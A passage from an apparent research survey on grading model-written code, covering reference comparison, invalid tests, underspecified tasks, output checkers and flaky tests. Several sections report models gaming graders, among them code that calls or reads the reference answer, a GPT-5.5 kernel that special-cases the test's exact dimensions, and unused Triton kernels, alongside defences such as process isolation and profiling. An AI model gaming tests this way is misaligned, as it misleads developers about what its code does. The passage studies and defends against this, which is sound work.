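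A simpler trick is for the generated code to call the reference. Early in their work, Baronio and colleagues saw a small model copy the PyTorch code into its answer, or wrap a broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch. Such a program returns the right output wherever it runs, unlike one that reads the scorer's answer, which fails outside the grader because there is no answer to read. It violates only the instruction to write a kernel, and comparing outputs can't detect that.

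### Keeping the answer out of reach

The KernelBench fault is easy to fix. Baronio and colleagues run the generated kernel before the reference, so the reference's result does not yet exist when the kernel runs. The same order would have kept o3 from finding the stored answer, unless the scorer had saved it earlier. Running the kernel first does not stop a program from calling the reference itself or tampering with the comparator.

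To prevent tampering, the generated program can run in its own process, receiving only the input and returning plain data. It then cannot inspect the scorer's function calls or redefine equality in the scorer's process. It must also have no access to the expected outputs on disk. Some training systems already start a new process for each evaluation so that a crash in one kernel does not disrupt the next evaluation. One is KernelGym, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built in *DR. KERNEL* to train models to write kernels in the GPU language Triton. Protecting the answer also requires separating the generated program from the reference within each evaluation.

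Graders can also prevent leftover values from passing as output. Wafer, a company that tests model-written kernels, empties PyTorch's store of reusable GPU memory between timing runs and checks that repeated runs give bit-identical results. A kernel that reads leftover memory will often fail that check. Emptying the store makes reuse less likely but does not erase the old values. A more direct method is to fill the output memory beforehand with a value that cannot be correct, so that any part the kernel leaves unwritten will not match the reference.

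None of these measures establishes that the generated code did the computation. Searching the code's text is a poor way to check this. AutoTriton, an earlier system, gave no reward to code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel, and its model learned to write kernels that its programs never called. Liu, Xu and colleagues found such cheating in about 10% of its programs on KernelBench's easiest level. KernelGym instead records which Triton kernels start, and marks a program incorrect if none does. Baronio and colleagues give zero to any program that contains PyTorch's neural-network functions, an error handler or Python's `pass` statement. Such rules can reject a program that uses a forbidden term harmlessly.

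A record of started kernels can also be misleading, because it doesn't show how much of the calculation they did. One program in *DR. KERNEL* used its own kernel for a simple sum and left the rest of the calculation to PyTorch. It passed the check because a kernel had run and the output was right. To discourage this, Liu, Xu and colleagues added rewards based on a profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time. They also capped the speed-up that counts towards the reward at 3, which limits how much a program can increase its reward by manipulating the timing.

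An implausible speed is also a useful warning. METR found many of its cases of cheating by reading the runs with abnormally high scores. It then read every other run on the same tasks and found far more, since many attempts at cheating had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. METR also had a language model look for cheating in the transcripts. On runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR compared this method with checking for high scores, and the two together found five cases. Checking only for high scores missed two, and the language model missed one.

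## Which inputs count and what the task leaves open

Even a correct, independent reference can cause false rejections if the task is underspecified, meaning that its text does not settle what a program should do on some input. The reference will still do something on that input. It may return 0, return nothing or crash, depending on how its author happened to write it. Differential checking treats this accidental behaviour as a requirement and rejects any program that behaves differently.

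Suppose the task is to "return the average of a student's marks, which are whole numbers from 0 to 100". Three different things can go wrong:

- The task forbids the input. A list that contains the mark 120 has no right output, so a difference on it means nothing.
- The task permits the input but leaves the output open. A student may have no marks yet, and for an empty list 0, None and an error are all reasonable. If the reference returns 0, a program that returns None fails.
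- The task permits the input, but only the reference's code states the output. The school wants 70.7 for the marks 70, 71 and 71, because its report cards show one decimal place, but nobody wrote this in the task. A program that returns 70.666… fails, and its author could not have known why.

The specification $S$ contains no input-output pair for the list with 120, several for the empty list, and exactly one for 70, 71 and 71. The grader should drop the list with 120. For 70, 71 and 71, the task text should state the rounding rule. For the empty list, the grader can drop the input or use a checker that accepts every reasonable answer. But the reference's code does not show whether returning 0 for an empty list is an accident or something the school relies on, so somebody has to ask.

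### What a divergence can mean

When two outputs differ, the generated program, the reference, or both may be wrong, or the task may allow both outputs. A reviewer can first check whether the input meets the task's conditions. If it doesn't, the difference is not evidence against either program. Otherwise, the reviewer can work out the correct output from the task text without looking at either program. For example, HumanEval's `valid_date` reference is wrong to reject 12-31-1999, because December has 31 days. If the text doesn't determine a single output, both programs may be right.

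In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies of how researchers judge bug fixes. They write that a divergence from the reference is the strongest evidence of an error when the input meets the task's conditions and the expected behaviour follows from the requirement.

One study ran machine-made fixes for Java bugs and the developers' own fixes on the same random inputs and compared the results. Of the 257 machine-made fixes that earlier researchers had labelled correct, 16 behaved differently from the developers' fixes. Inspection showed that ten of these were wrong and six were false alarms, caused partly by forbidden inputs and partly by imperfections or optimisations in the developers' fixes.

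False alarms thus made up 38% of the divergences among fixes that researchers had believed correct. The same tests found divergences in 274 of the 381 fixes labelled wrong. If those labels were right, false alarms made up only 2% of all 290 divergences. The chance that a divergence is a real error therefore depends on what share of the programs is wrong. As a model in training writes fewer wrong programs, false alarms become a larger share of the failures it receives.

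### Contracts and validators

Input contracts, such as `assert n > 0`, specify in advance which inputs count. EvalPlus makes new inputs by changing valid ones slightly, for example by adding or subtracting 1 from a whole number, so it can turn n = 1 into n = 0, which the assertion rejects. EvalPlus then makes further inputs from those that pass. Without this check, one forbidden input would lead to more. Liu and colleagues also suggest giving the model the contract, to make clear that its code need not handle n = 0.

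A contract can hide a bug if its author takes the conditions from the reference instead of the task. In HumanEval's problem 76, the reference can run forever when n = 0. A contract that bans n = 0 would remove this failure whether or not the task was meant to allow that input. Contracts also don't help with the school's rounding rule, because they describe only inputs.

Without a contract, a tester might judge inputs by whether the reference crashes on them. *DIFUZZI* (2026), a tool that scores how similarly two programs behave, generated about 459,000 inputs, and only 8 made the reference fail. This is weak evidence that most of the inputs were valid, because many programs return something meaningless on a forbidden input instead of failing. For example, a program that orders jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on has no correct answer if the dependencies form a circle. A common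 algorithm repeatedly picks a job whose dependencies are all already in the list, so on a circular input it stops early and returns an incomplete list.

A validator is a separate program that tests an input against every constraint in the task. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a validator for each of 11,690 programming-contest problems. Another model wrote a program to generate test inputs. Whenever the validator rejected an input, it reported the broken constraint, and the second model revised its generator until every input passed. The researchers then ran a known correct solution on the inputs to get the expected outputs.

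The validators can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues ran each one on the sample inputs in the problem statement, and a rejected sample revealed a coding mistake. They had no automatic way to find constraints the model had overlooked.

The paper's example validator accepts inputs that the problem statement forbids. The problem concerns maps whose countries are polygons, and no two countries may overlap. The validator checks whether a corner of one polygon lies strictly inside another and whether any edges cross. Two identical squares, one on top of the other, would pass both checks. The statement also limits an input to 35 maps, but the validator doesn't count them.

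### What invalid tests did to CodeContests

The problems came from CodeContests, a widely used training set. Contest sites publish their problems but usually keep the tests secret, so the dataset's builders made extra tests by altering existing ones. This often breaks a constraint, for instance by adding a dependency that creates a cycle. When Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests, only 67.1% passed.

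That figure depends on the accuracy of the validators. It will be too high if they overlook constraints and too low if they add conditions that the task does not contain. The new tests score 100% because the same validators had already filtered them, so that score is not independent evidence that the tests are valid.

A few invalid tests can spoil a suite, just as a few wrong expected outputs can. CodeContests has about 101 tests per problem. If 33 are invalid, and a correct program has a 5% chance of differing from the stored output on each, independently of the others, it fails the suite with probability

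$$1 - 0.95^{33} \approx 0.82.$$

The invalid tests were surely not spread so evenly, since some problems have hardly any constraints to break.

Wang and colleagues measured the damage using real submissions that the contest sites had already judged. They took up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each problem and kept the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each. This gave 1.72 million submissions and more than 300 million program runs. For each problem, they calculated the share of correct submissions that the tests accepted and the share of incorrect ones that the tests rejected.

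For more than 4,000 problems, about two in five, the original tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. A model that solved these problems would rarely earn a reward. A study that measured only false acceptances would have rated these tests as excellent, because it would not have counted the correct submissions they rejected.

Wang and colleagues found that the two main causes were invalid inputs and a lack of checkers for problems with several right answers, but they do not say how many problems each cause affected. Their repaired dataset, CodeContests+, has validated inputs and checkers. Its smallest version, with only 25 tests per problem, has over 80% more problems with accurate verdicts than the original dataset. The largest, with 98 tests per problem, has almost twice as many as the original.

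They then trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on each dataset. The reward was +1 if a program passed every test and −1 otherwise. The table gives the share of problems solved in a single attempt on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, averaged over 15 attempts.

| Difficulty | Trained on CodeContests | Trained on CodeContests+ | Gain in percentage points |
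|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% | 1.1 |

The gains are modest considering how bad the original tests were. One likely reason is that when every attempt at a problem gets −1, no attempt scores higher than another, so the problem wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model anything wrong.

The experiment cannot show what produced the gains, because the inputs and the checkers changed together. The choice of problems may also have mattered. The repaired set used in training contained only problems whose new tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues state in one place that both training runs used the same problems, but elsewhere they describe comparing this filtered subset with the original CodeContests.

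### Inputs that are too easy

Tests designed to avoid forbidden inputs can also leave out so many permitted ones that a trivial program matches the reference on every test. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels. One of its tasks is to speed up ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench draws the test inputs at random between 0 and 1, so the right output is always the input itself.

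OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU program that returns the input unchanged if it has the exact dimensions used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and runs a proper ReLU kernel otherwise. The program passed the correctness check and ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch because it computed nothing on the test input. Tests with other dimensions would have missed this, but changing the sign of the numbers in the test input exposes it.

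Even here, the task text is somewhat ambiguous about which inputs count. KernelBench shows the model the code that creates the test inputs. If that code defines the allowed inputs, they are all positive, and a ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged is correct. But a ReLU is useful only if some of its inputs can be negative. A written specification of the allowed inputs, such as "any finite numbers in an array of this size", would remove the ambiguity.

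Zhang and colleagues tested kernels on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01, and −1. They kept the dimensions fixed because fast kernels legitimately depend on them. For 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models had written a kernel that passed on the original inputs but failed on a multiplied version. Of these 35, 26 were among the 100 simplest problems, which consist of a single operation. Some kernels failed because they lost accuracy on larger or smaller numbers, not because they used a trick.

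New inputs also have to be valid, so Zhang and colleagues first ran the reference on all 1,000 combinations of problem and input version and dropped the two on which it failed or returned infinite or undefined values. One was the cumulative product (which multiplies the numbers in a row one after another) with inputs three times their usual size.

On that same problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that stops as soon as the running product reaches 0 and leaves zeros in the rest of the row. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small to represent and rounds to 0 within about the first 150 of 32,768 numbers, so the kernel skips almost all the work. It passed on every remaining version of the inputs, and Zhang and colleagues class it as a trick. But its output is right on every finite input, because zero times any finite number is zero. It is wrong only if an infinite or undefined value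 follows the zero, and the task doesn't say whether such inputs count. The measured speed depends on the inputs, though, because the shortcut saves nothing on rows whose product never reaches 0.

A plainly wrong kernel by another model, Kimi K2.6, also passed all the versions. The task was to compare a table of predictions with a list of targets and average the errors. The kernel matched targets to rows instead of columns, but because the inputs were random, this barely changed the average over a billion entries. Multiplying the inputs by a constant doesn't help, because they remain just as random. The mistake would show up if the predictions were larger in columns whose target is 1, as a useful model's would be.

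A program that skips the reference's calculation is sometimes still correct. In three KernelBench problems, the reference returns 0 for every input, in one case because it takes a single number and subtracts its average, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5 detected this and wrote programs that just return zeros, which ran up to 235 times as fast as PyTorch. No test input can distinguish such a program from one that does the full calculation, so Zhang and colleagues removed the three problems.

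### Requirements that only the tests contain

In larger tasks, the missing information is often a name or a format. *SETA* (2026), which builds training tasks for agents that work in a terminal, describes a task to write a script that archives project folders and produces a report. The instruction describes the report in ordinary language, but the tests require four exact names or values. In each of five attempts, GPT-5.4 chose different wording for all four and failed the same two tests.

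Running the reference solution on the tests did not reveal the problem, because the same model had written both and used the same wording in each. That model also consistently missed the problem when asked to check its own instruction for ambiguity. A separate model, which had no memory of how the task was built and could read the failed attempts, caught the mismatch.

Tests taken from real projects have similar faults. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes two examples from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. In one, a user asks for type hints to appear in diagrams, but the tests import a helper function, `get_annotation`, that the request never mentions. In the other, the request is about one missing root in a mathematical function, but the tests also check fixes for other problems.

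*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses two language models from different families to find tests that check behavior the task leaves open. The models are given only the task description and the tests. On the tasks that both models flagged, 61% of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests passed once those tests were relaxed. Some of these patches may still be incorrect, because a relaxed test checks less.

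Careful writing reduces ambiguity in task descriptions but doesn't remove it. *TestJack* (2026) counts a requirement as ambiguous if the task description does not state it and most of the models that passed the task did not meet it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the benchmark DeepSWE were underspecified, although its authors had written the descriptions from scratch and reviewed them.

An ambiguous description is harmless if the tests don't cover the ambiguous cases. One task description in *TestJack* was unclear about what a status flag should show for an empty log window with automatic scrolling turned off. The official tests checked the initial state only with scrolling turned on, where both interpretations give the same result.

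### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

Bug reports leave much more open than contest problems do, because they describe what went wrong rather than everything the repaired program should do. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that were written by three coding systems and had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. For each one, a tool called PatchDiff prompted a language model to write tests that either the generated patch or the developers' patch would pass, but not both. It ran each test 20 times with both patches to discard results that varied by chance.

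PatchDiff found a divergence in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The researchers then inspected 77 of these by hand:

| Judgment | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. When automatic evaluation was off, the library mistakenly rejected ordinary point coordinates as imaginary. The generated patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The test that exposed the mistake created a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version still rejected. In this case, the library's existing rule against imaginary coordinates was enough to determine which patch was right.

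Users of Matplotlib, a plotting library, could not save certain figures to a file because a figure contained a link to the window displaying it. The generated patch removed the link when saving and left it empty after loading, while the developers' patch made it available again after loading. The bug report doesn't specify whether the link should be available after loading, and nothing else settles which behavior is correct.

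Of the four correct patches, two diverged only because the developers had also changed something unrelated to the bug. The other two diverged on forbidden inputs.

If a grader failed every divergent patch, at least 5% of the failures in this sample would be false rejections. The share could be as high as 71% if all the undecided patches were acceptable. Ignoring divergences would let wrong patches through, since half of the 22 wrong patches passed all the developers' tests, including those that SWE-bench does not normally run. From the sample, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of all 877 patches are wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that this estimate assumes the sample represents the other divergent patches.

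In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to add stricter tests without requiring the developers' exact behaviour. A language model that could see the developers' patch wrote new tests, then relaxed details such as fixed error messages. Next, it produced variants of the patch, and three models voted on whether each variant was equivalent to the original. The first model loosened any test that an equivalent variant failed, and wrote another test whenever a wrong variant passed them all. This can still miss tests that are too strict, because variants of the developers' patch are probably more similar to it than an independently written fix would be.

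According to Wu and colleagues, an inspection of all 500 SWE-ABS tasks before the main evaluation found 53 with new tests that depended on the developers' particular solution. These tests were revised or removed. The final suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, but their main example is debatable. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to the database program PostgreSQL. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. The new test uses a non-text password, such as a whole number, and rejects 25 patches that leave out the conversion. Those patches are wrong only if Django allows such passwords, and the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not specify whether it does.

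## Tasks with more than one right output

Some tasks deliberately allow more than one correct output. For example, the instruction "Print any schedule in which every job comes after the jobs it depends on" is clear, but many schedules may satisfy it.

A specification is a function if every permitted input has exactly one acceptable output. Many tasks allow several outputs for some inputs, which makes the specification a relation, a set of acceptable input-output pairs. For example, a database query that sorts rows by a column with ties can return the tied rows in any order. A reference implementation that always gives the same output for the same input is a function, so comparing generated code with it allows only one arbitrarily chosen acceptable output for each input.

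Programmers call the scheduling task topological sorting, and draw the jobs as nodes of a graph with an arrow for each dependency. If job 3 depends on jobs 1 and 2, the orders 1 2 3 and 2 1 3 are both right. A chain, in which each job depends on the one before, has a single right order, while n jobs without any dependencies can come in all n! orders. Wang and colleagues, who built CodeContests+, point out that no dataset could list and store them all. Even ten jobs in five dependent pairs have

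$$\frac{10!}{2^5} = 113{,}400$$

right orders. If correct programs chose among these at random, a single stored answer would reject all but one in 113,400 of them. In practice more would match, because many programs use the same textbook method and take the lowest-numbered available job first. A program that uses another method is just as correct, but it fails.

A looser comparator cannot solve this if it looks only at the two outputs. Suppose the stored order is 1 2 3 and the program prints 2 1 3. The program is wrong if job 2 depends on job 1, but may be right if it doesn't. The comparator has to check the input to tell which case applies.

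### Checking an answer without comparing it

A checker reads the input and the program's output and decides whether they form an acceptable pair. For topological sorting with jobs numbered from 1 to n, it can work like this:

1. Read n and the list of dependencies from the input.
2. Read the program's output, and reject it unless it consists of exactly n whole numbers between 1 and n.
3. Record the position of each job in the output, and reject the output if any job appears twice.
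4. For each dependency, look up the positions of the two jobs, and reject the output if a job comes before one it depends on.
5. Accept the output.

Steps 2 and 3 ensure that every job appears, because n different numbers between 1 and n must include every number in that range. Without these steps, a program might pass by printing nothing, since an empty list puts no job in the wrong place. The checker doesn't use the reference's output, so a bug in the reference cannot affect the verdict.

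In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) set up a judge for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Six needed custom checkers, which experienced competitive programmers wrote. For one problem, the program prints a series of swaps that should turn one string into another. The checker carries out the swaps, enforces the limit on their number and confirms that the final string matches the target. Another checker tests a proposed assignment of truth-tellers and liars against every claim in the puzzle.

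Checking is harder if the program may answer that no solution exists. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that asks for four sticks from a list that form an isosceles trapezoid, or −1 if there are none. The checker can verify four given sticks with a little arithmetic, but to verify −1 it has to search for a solution itself or trust that the reference would have found one if it existed.

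Builders of automatic graders differ in how far they let a checker rely on the reference. In *CodeContests-O* (2026), a language model writes a checker that tests whether the program's output is consistent with the reference output. *Solvita* (2026) prompts the model to verify the output independently. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) goes furthest by having two models, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, each work out the judging rule from the problem statement, without seeing the expected outputs or each other's work. This keeps reference bugs out of the checker. But if a problem has a single right answer that is hard to verify, an independent checker must solve the problem itself, which makes it a second reference that can also be wrong.

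### When the output must be the best possible

Many tasks ask for the shortest route or the cheapest plan. Several answers may tie for best, so exact comparison fails here too. A checker can verify that an answer is valid, but a valid answer may not be the best one. The usual solution is to take the best value from the reference, but then a bug in the reference can again make the check wrong.

Suppose the task is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible, using coins of 1, 3, 4 and 5. For 8, both 5 + 3 and 4 + 4 are right, so the checker accepts any answer that uses only these coins, adds up to the amount and has as many coins as the reference's answer. If the reference always takes the largest coin that fits, it gets 8 right but pays 7 as 5 + 1 + 1, although 4 + 3 needs only two coins. For 7, the checker then accepts a generated program with the same flaw and rejects a correct one because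 it uses two coins instead of three.

Codeforces, a programming contest site, describes a convention in its guide to checkers in which a checker reads files containing the input, the participant's output and the answer of the jury (the organisers). When the answer has to be optimal, the checker compares the participant's answer with the jury's. OI Wiki, a reference site for competitive programmers, gives an example that uses testlib, a widely used library for writing checkers, in which the participant must find a path with the largest possible total weight. The checker rejects the participant's answer if its total is smaller than the jury's and accepts it if the totals are equal. If the participant's total is larger, the checker reports a failure of the judge instead of accepting or rejecting the answer. Codeforces describes this result, in its guide to a related type of judging program,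 as a critical internal error or an incorrect jury answer.

The checker in the example reads both paths with the same function, which rejects any path that uses a missing edge. Zlobober, the author of a testlib guide, presents this as a standard pattern for answers with several parts. The *User Guide* for CPLib, another checker library, describes giving "Wrong Answer" for a fault in the participant's output and "Internal Error" for the same fault in the jury's. Testing the jury's answer matters because an invalid answer can look better than any valid one. If the coin reference paid 7 with a nonexistent 7 coin, every correct program would seem to use too many coins.

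That test misses a reference answer that is valid but not optimal. The error shows up only when a program finds a better answer. For small inputs, exhaustive search, as in *ALGO*, can find the optimum more reliably.

Training systems also need a rule for programs that appear to beat the reference. A reward of 0 would penalize the model for outperforming a faulty reference. An automatic reward of 1 is also risky, because the checker may be wrong. If it doesn't check whether each coin is an allowed denomination, a program could appear to beat the reference by printing a nonexistent coin of 7. It is safer to leave the program out of the training update and save the input and both outputs for review. If the better answer is valid, the reviewer can correct the stored optimum and regrade the other programs.

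### How often exact matching fails

*ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for running and grading programs during reinforcement learning, measured how common these tasks are in training data. A language model, Qwen3-235B, read the descriptions of 34,757 Python problems from a public training set and judged whether exact matching would be enough for each. It labelled 14.57% of them, about 5,060, as needing a checker. Of these, 78.26% allow several answers and 21.74% need a numerical tolerance.

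Other collections have a similar or higher share of problems with more than one right output. The six such problems from the USA Computing Olympiad are 15% of that set, and *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the share on Codeforces at about a quarter.

Zheng and colleagues then compared the outputs of reference solutions with the stored outputs. For problems labelled as needing a checker, 59.01% of the reference solutions failed exact matching. This can happen if the stored outputs came from a different solution.

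Zheng and colleagues count all these failures as false rejections, which probably overstates the number slightly, since large collections also contain wrong references. Of the 41% that passed, some must have made the same choices as the program that produced the stored outputs, and others may belong to problems that the model mislabelled. Exact matching therefore accepted some correct solutions to problems with several right answers, but it rejected more than half. During training, which right answers will be rewarded cannot be predicted from the task description.

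### Checkers written by language models

Writing 5,000 checkers by hand is impractical, so Zheng and colleagues had language models write them. The model receives the problem and an example checker, and writes a Python program that reads the input, the reference output and the generated program's output. ScaleBox uses the checker only if the checker accepts the reference solution and rejects empty or known wrong outputs. If the checker fails, the model writes another.

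Zheng and colleagues tested the accuracy of such checkers on 27 difficult problems from AetherCode, a contest benchmark with human-written checkers. The test used 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions.

| Model that wrote the checkers | Correct submissions accepted | Incorrect submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% |
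| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% |

Zheng and colleagues sampled up to 20 checkers per problem and evaluated only the valid ones, so the table's figures exclude failures to produce a working checker.

The false acceptances matter most when the model being trained is weak. Say that a fifth of its programs are correct and that it trains with DeepSeek-V3.2's checkers, which accept 90% of correct programs and 13.5% of wrong ones. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is then

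$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.135}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.135} = 0.375.$$

More than a third of the rewards would go to wrong programs. The rate may be lower on ordinary training problems, which are easier to check than these 27.

ScaleBox saves time by running the checker only if exact matching has failed. The checker can therefore turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, so an output that matches a wrong reference passes without the checker running. The prompt also lets the checker use the reference output to save computation, so for optimisation tasks the checker can copy the reference's value. Because it can only accept or reject, the checker cannot report that a program has found a better solution than the reference.

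### What the checkers added in training

Zheng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with and without checkers. They used a set of about 26,000 problems, 2,800 of which needed a checker, and a subset of 1,200 of those 2,800. The table shows the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on two editions of LiveCodeBench, averaged over four attempts.

| Training problems | Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
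|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25.09% | 27.21% |
| 1,200 | Exact matching | 27.24% | 27.94% |
| 1,200 | With checkers | 33.15% | 32.35% |
| 26,000 | Exact matching | 37.19% | 34.12% |
| 26,000 | With checkers | 38.17% | 36.03% |

On the small set, checkers added 5.9 and 4.4 percentage points. But its 1,200 problems are the ones where the checker accepted the reference solution and exact matching rejected it. On these problems, exact matching could reward a correct program only if it happened to print the stored outputs, which the reference solution had not done. The result shows that a model learns more from a working reward than from one that is broken on every problem, which doesn't happen with ordinary training sets.

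On the full set, which better reflects the benefit in practice, the gains were 1.0 and 1.9 points. The two editions contain 279 and 170 problems, so each gain is about three problems. Random variation between attempts could produce differences of that size, although scores rose on both editions.

LiveCodeBench may also understate the benefit. According to Wang and colleagues, it has no custom checkers, so it is a poor test of a model's improvement on tasks with several right answers.

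### Errors in checkers

Like a comparator, a checker can be too permissive or too strict. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a permissive checker in CodeContests+. The task is to split a phone number into hyphen-separated groups of two or three digits, so 12345 can become 12-345 or 123-45. The checker deletes all spaces from the output, splits it at the hyphens, checks the length of each group and compares the joined digits with the original number.

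This lets some badly formed answers through. The checker accepts "1 2-345" because it has already deleted the space, and "12-345-" because the function that splits the text ignores a hyphen at the end. The repaired checker examines every character and rejects both. But it also rejects a correct answer followed by a single space, which many graders would ignore.

To find such errors, Shi and colleagues had a language model try to fool each checker. The model reads the problem and the checker's code, then writes a wrong output that the checker might accept and a right output, different from the usual one, that the checker might reject. If the checker misjudges either output, the model uses the failed case to rewrite the checker. The process stops after a fixed number of unsuccessful attempts in a row.

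The attacking model can be mistaken about which outputs are right, and a repair based on that mistake would damage a good checker. Shi and colleagues therefore restrict these attacks to tiny inputs, require the model to derive the right output step by step, and have a second model review the result. For some problems, checking an output is a hard algorithmic task, such as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. Human experts intervened for these, in fewer than 5% of cases.

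Shi and colleagues measured the effect of repairing checkers on 1,000 CodeContests+ problems that need them, after removing invalid test inputs. The repaired checkers raised the share of correct submissions accepted from 95.5% to 96.6%, and the share of incorrect ones rejected from 82.1% to 84.0%. Adding new test inputs then raised the latter to 96.1%. So most of the incorrect submissions that got past the repaired checkers passed because the original inputs didn't expose their errors, and even a perfect checker would not have caught them.

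Those figures come from submissions that people wrote to solve the problem. A permissive checker can do more harm in reinforcement learning, because the model produces many thousands of outputs and each wrong one that the checker accepts makes similar outputs more likely. With exact matching, a wrong output passes only if it equals a wrong reference output, whereas a faulty checker may accept a whole class of outputs that take no work to produce, such as an empty list. Developers can find these outputs before training by trying to make the checker accept wrong answers.

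It takes less work to have a model review each checker once. Fu and colleagues tried this on 700 problems that need checkers, counting a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. The first versions were valid for 334 problems. After a model looked for logical faults and corrected the code, 426 problems had valid checkers and 274, or 39%, did not.

Fu and colleagues say that the changes were mainly stricter validity checks and more reasonable tolerances, and that these reduced false acceptances. The count of valid checkers does not show that false acceptances fell. The researchers do not say that the test cases include wrong outputs, and if the test cases include none, a checker that accepts everything would score 100%. ScaleBox also requires a checker to reject some wrong outputs, which at least rules out a checker that accepts everything.

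### Leaving these problems out

Some researchers avoid checkers by dropping the problems that need them. Yang and colleagues excluded every such Codeforces problem from TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of how well language models write tests that expose faulty programs. They kept a remaining problem only if ten correct human solutions gave identical outputs on the same inputs. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) removes problems with several valid answers, along with interactive ones, from its training data to avoid rejecting correct programs.

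Excluding these problems is reasonable for a benchmark like TestCase-Eval, since 500 problems with reliable verdicts are more useful than a larger number with doubtful ones. In training, however, it changes the mix of tasks the model is trained on. The excluded problems may be only 15% to 25% of the total, but most of them ask the program to construct something, such as a route, a schedule or an arrangement. Most of the remaining problems ask for a number, a yes or no, or a result that the input fully determines. A model trained on them will often have to compute the length of the shortest route but seldom print the route itself.

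Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters. Zheng and colleagues trained on the same 26,000 problems with checkers and with exact matching, but not on only the roughly 23,000 that need no checker. So the gain of 1 to 2 points from checkers could come from what the model learned on the other 2,800 problems, or just from no longer rejecting correct solutions to them. Dropping those problems would also have removed the false rejections.

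Filters based on agreement can exclude correct answers less visibly. For its reasoning model *Magistral* (2025), Mistral ran the available solutions on every test and discarded tests with too little agreement. Fu and colleagues keep an input only if two reference solutions give identical outputs on it. A topological sorting problem could survive such a filter, but with a distorted set of tests. Many of the remaining inputs would be chains with only one right order, so a program that mishandles branching graphs might pass. The others would be graphs on which the reference solutions happened to produce the same order, and a correct program that produced a different one would still fail.

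Task authors can also rewrite a problem so that only one answer is right. For topological sorting, they could ask for the order that always takes the lowest-numbered available job next. Exact matching then works, and the model still has to construct a schedule. But the task is slightly harder, because the program must find the lowest-numbered available job instead of taking any available one. Task authors also have to regenerate the expected outputs with a reference that follows the new rule.

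## Outputs that vary between runs, and canonical forms

A program is nondeterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input. This is a separate problem from a task having several right answers. A reference and a generated program may print different valid schedules, but if each program's schedule stays the same between runs, exact comparison wrongly rejects the generated program every time. When either program is nondeterministic, the verdict can change between runs even if the code has not changed.

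The two problems can also occur together, as in a program that prints the jobs in a random valid order.

### Where the variation comes from

Testers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, define this for $n$ runs, where $r_i$ is 1 if run $i$ passes and 0 if it fails, crashes or times out. The test is flaky if

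$$0 < \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i < n.$$

The definition depends on $n$, so a test that fails once in 500 runs will usually look stable in ten. The usual sources of variation are:

- Random numbers: a program trains a small neural network from random starting weights and reports a slightly different accuracy each time.
- Hash order: a program prints the words in a Python set, whose order changes each time the interpreter starts.
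- Threads: two threads each read a counter at 5, add 1 and write back 6, so the program loses one of the two additions. On another run the threads take turns and the counter reaches 7.
- Clocks: a function computes a person's age from today's date, so a stored output becomes wrong on the next birthday.
- Uninitialised memory: a C program adds up a list in a variable that it never set to 0, and the total includes whatever was in memory before.

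Parallel programs can also add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding.

Berndt and colleagues had two language models extend the tests of four database systems, then inspected 115 flaky tests by hand. In 72 of them (63%), the test relied on an order that the software does not guarantee. The share is probably lower in other kinds of software, because a database may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one. The models also copied flakiness from their examples. When the researchers planted a flaky check in the existing test files, it reappeared in two-thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL.

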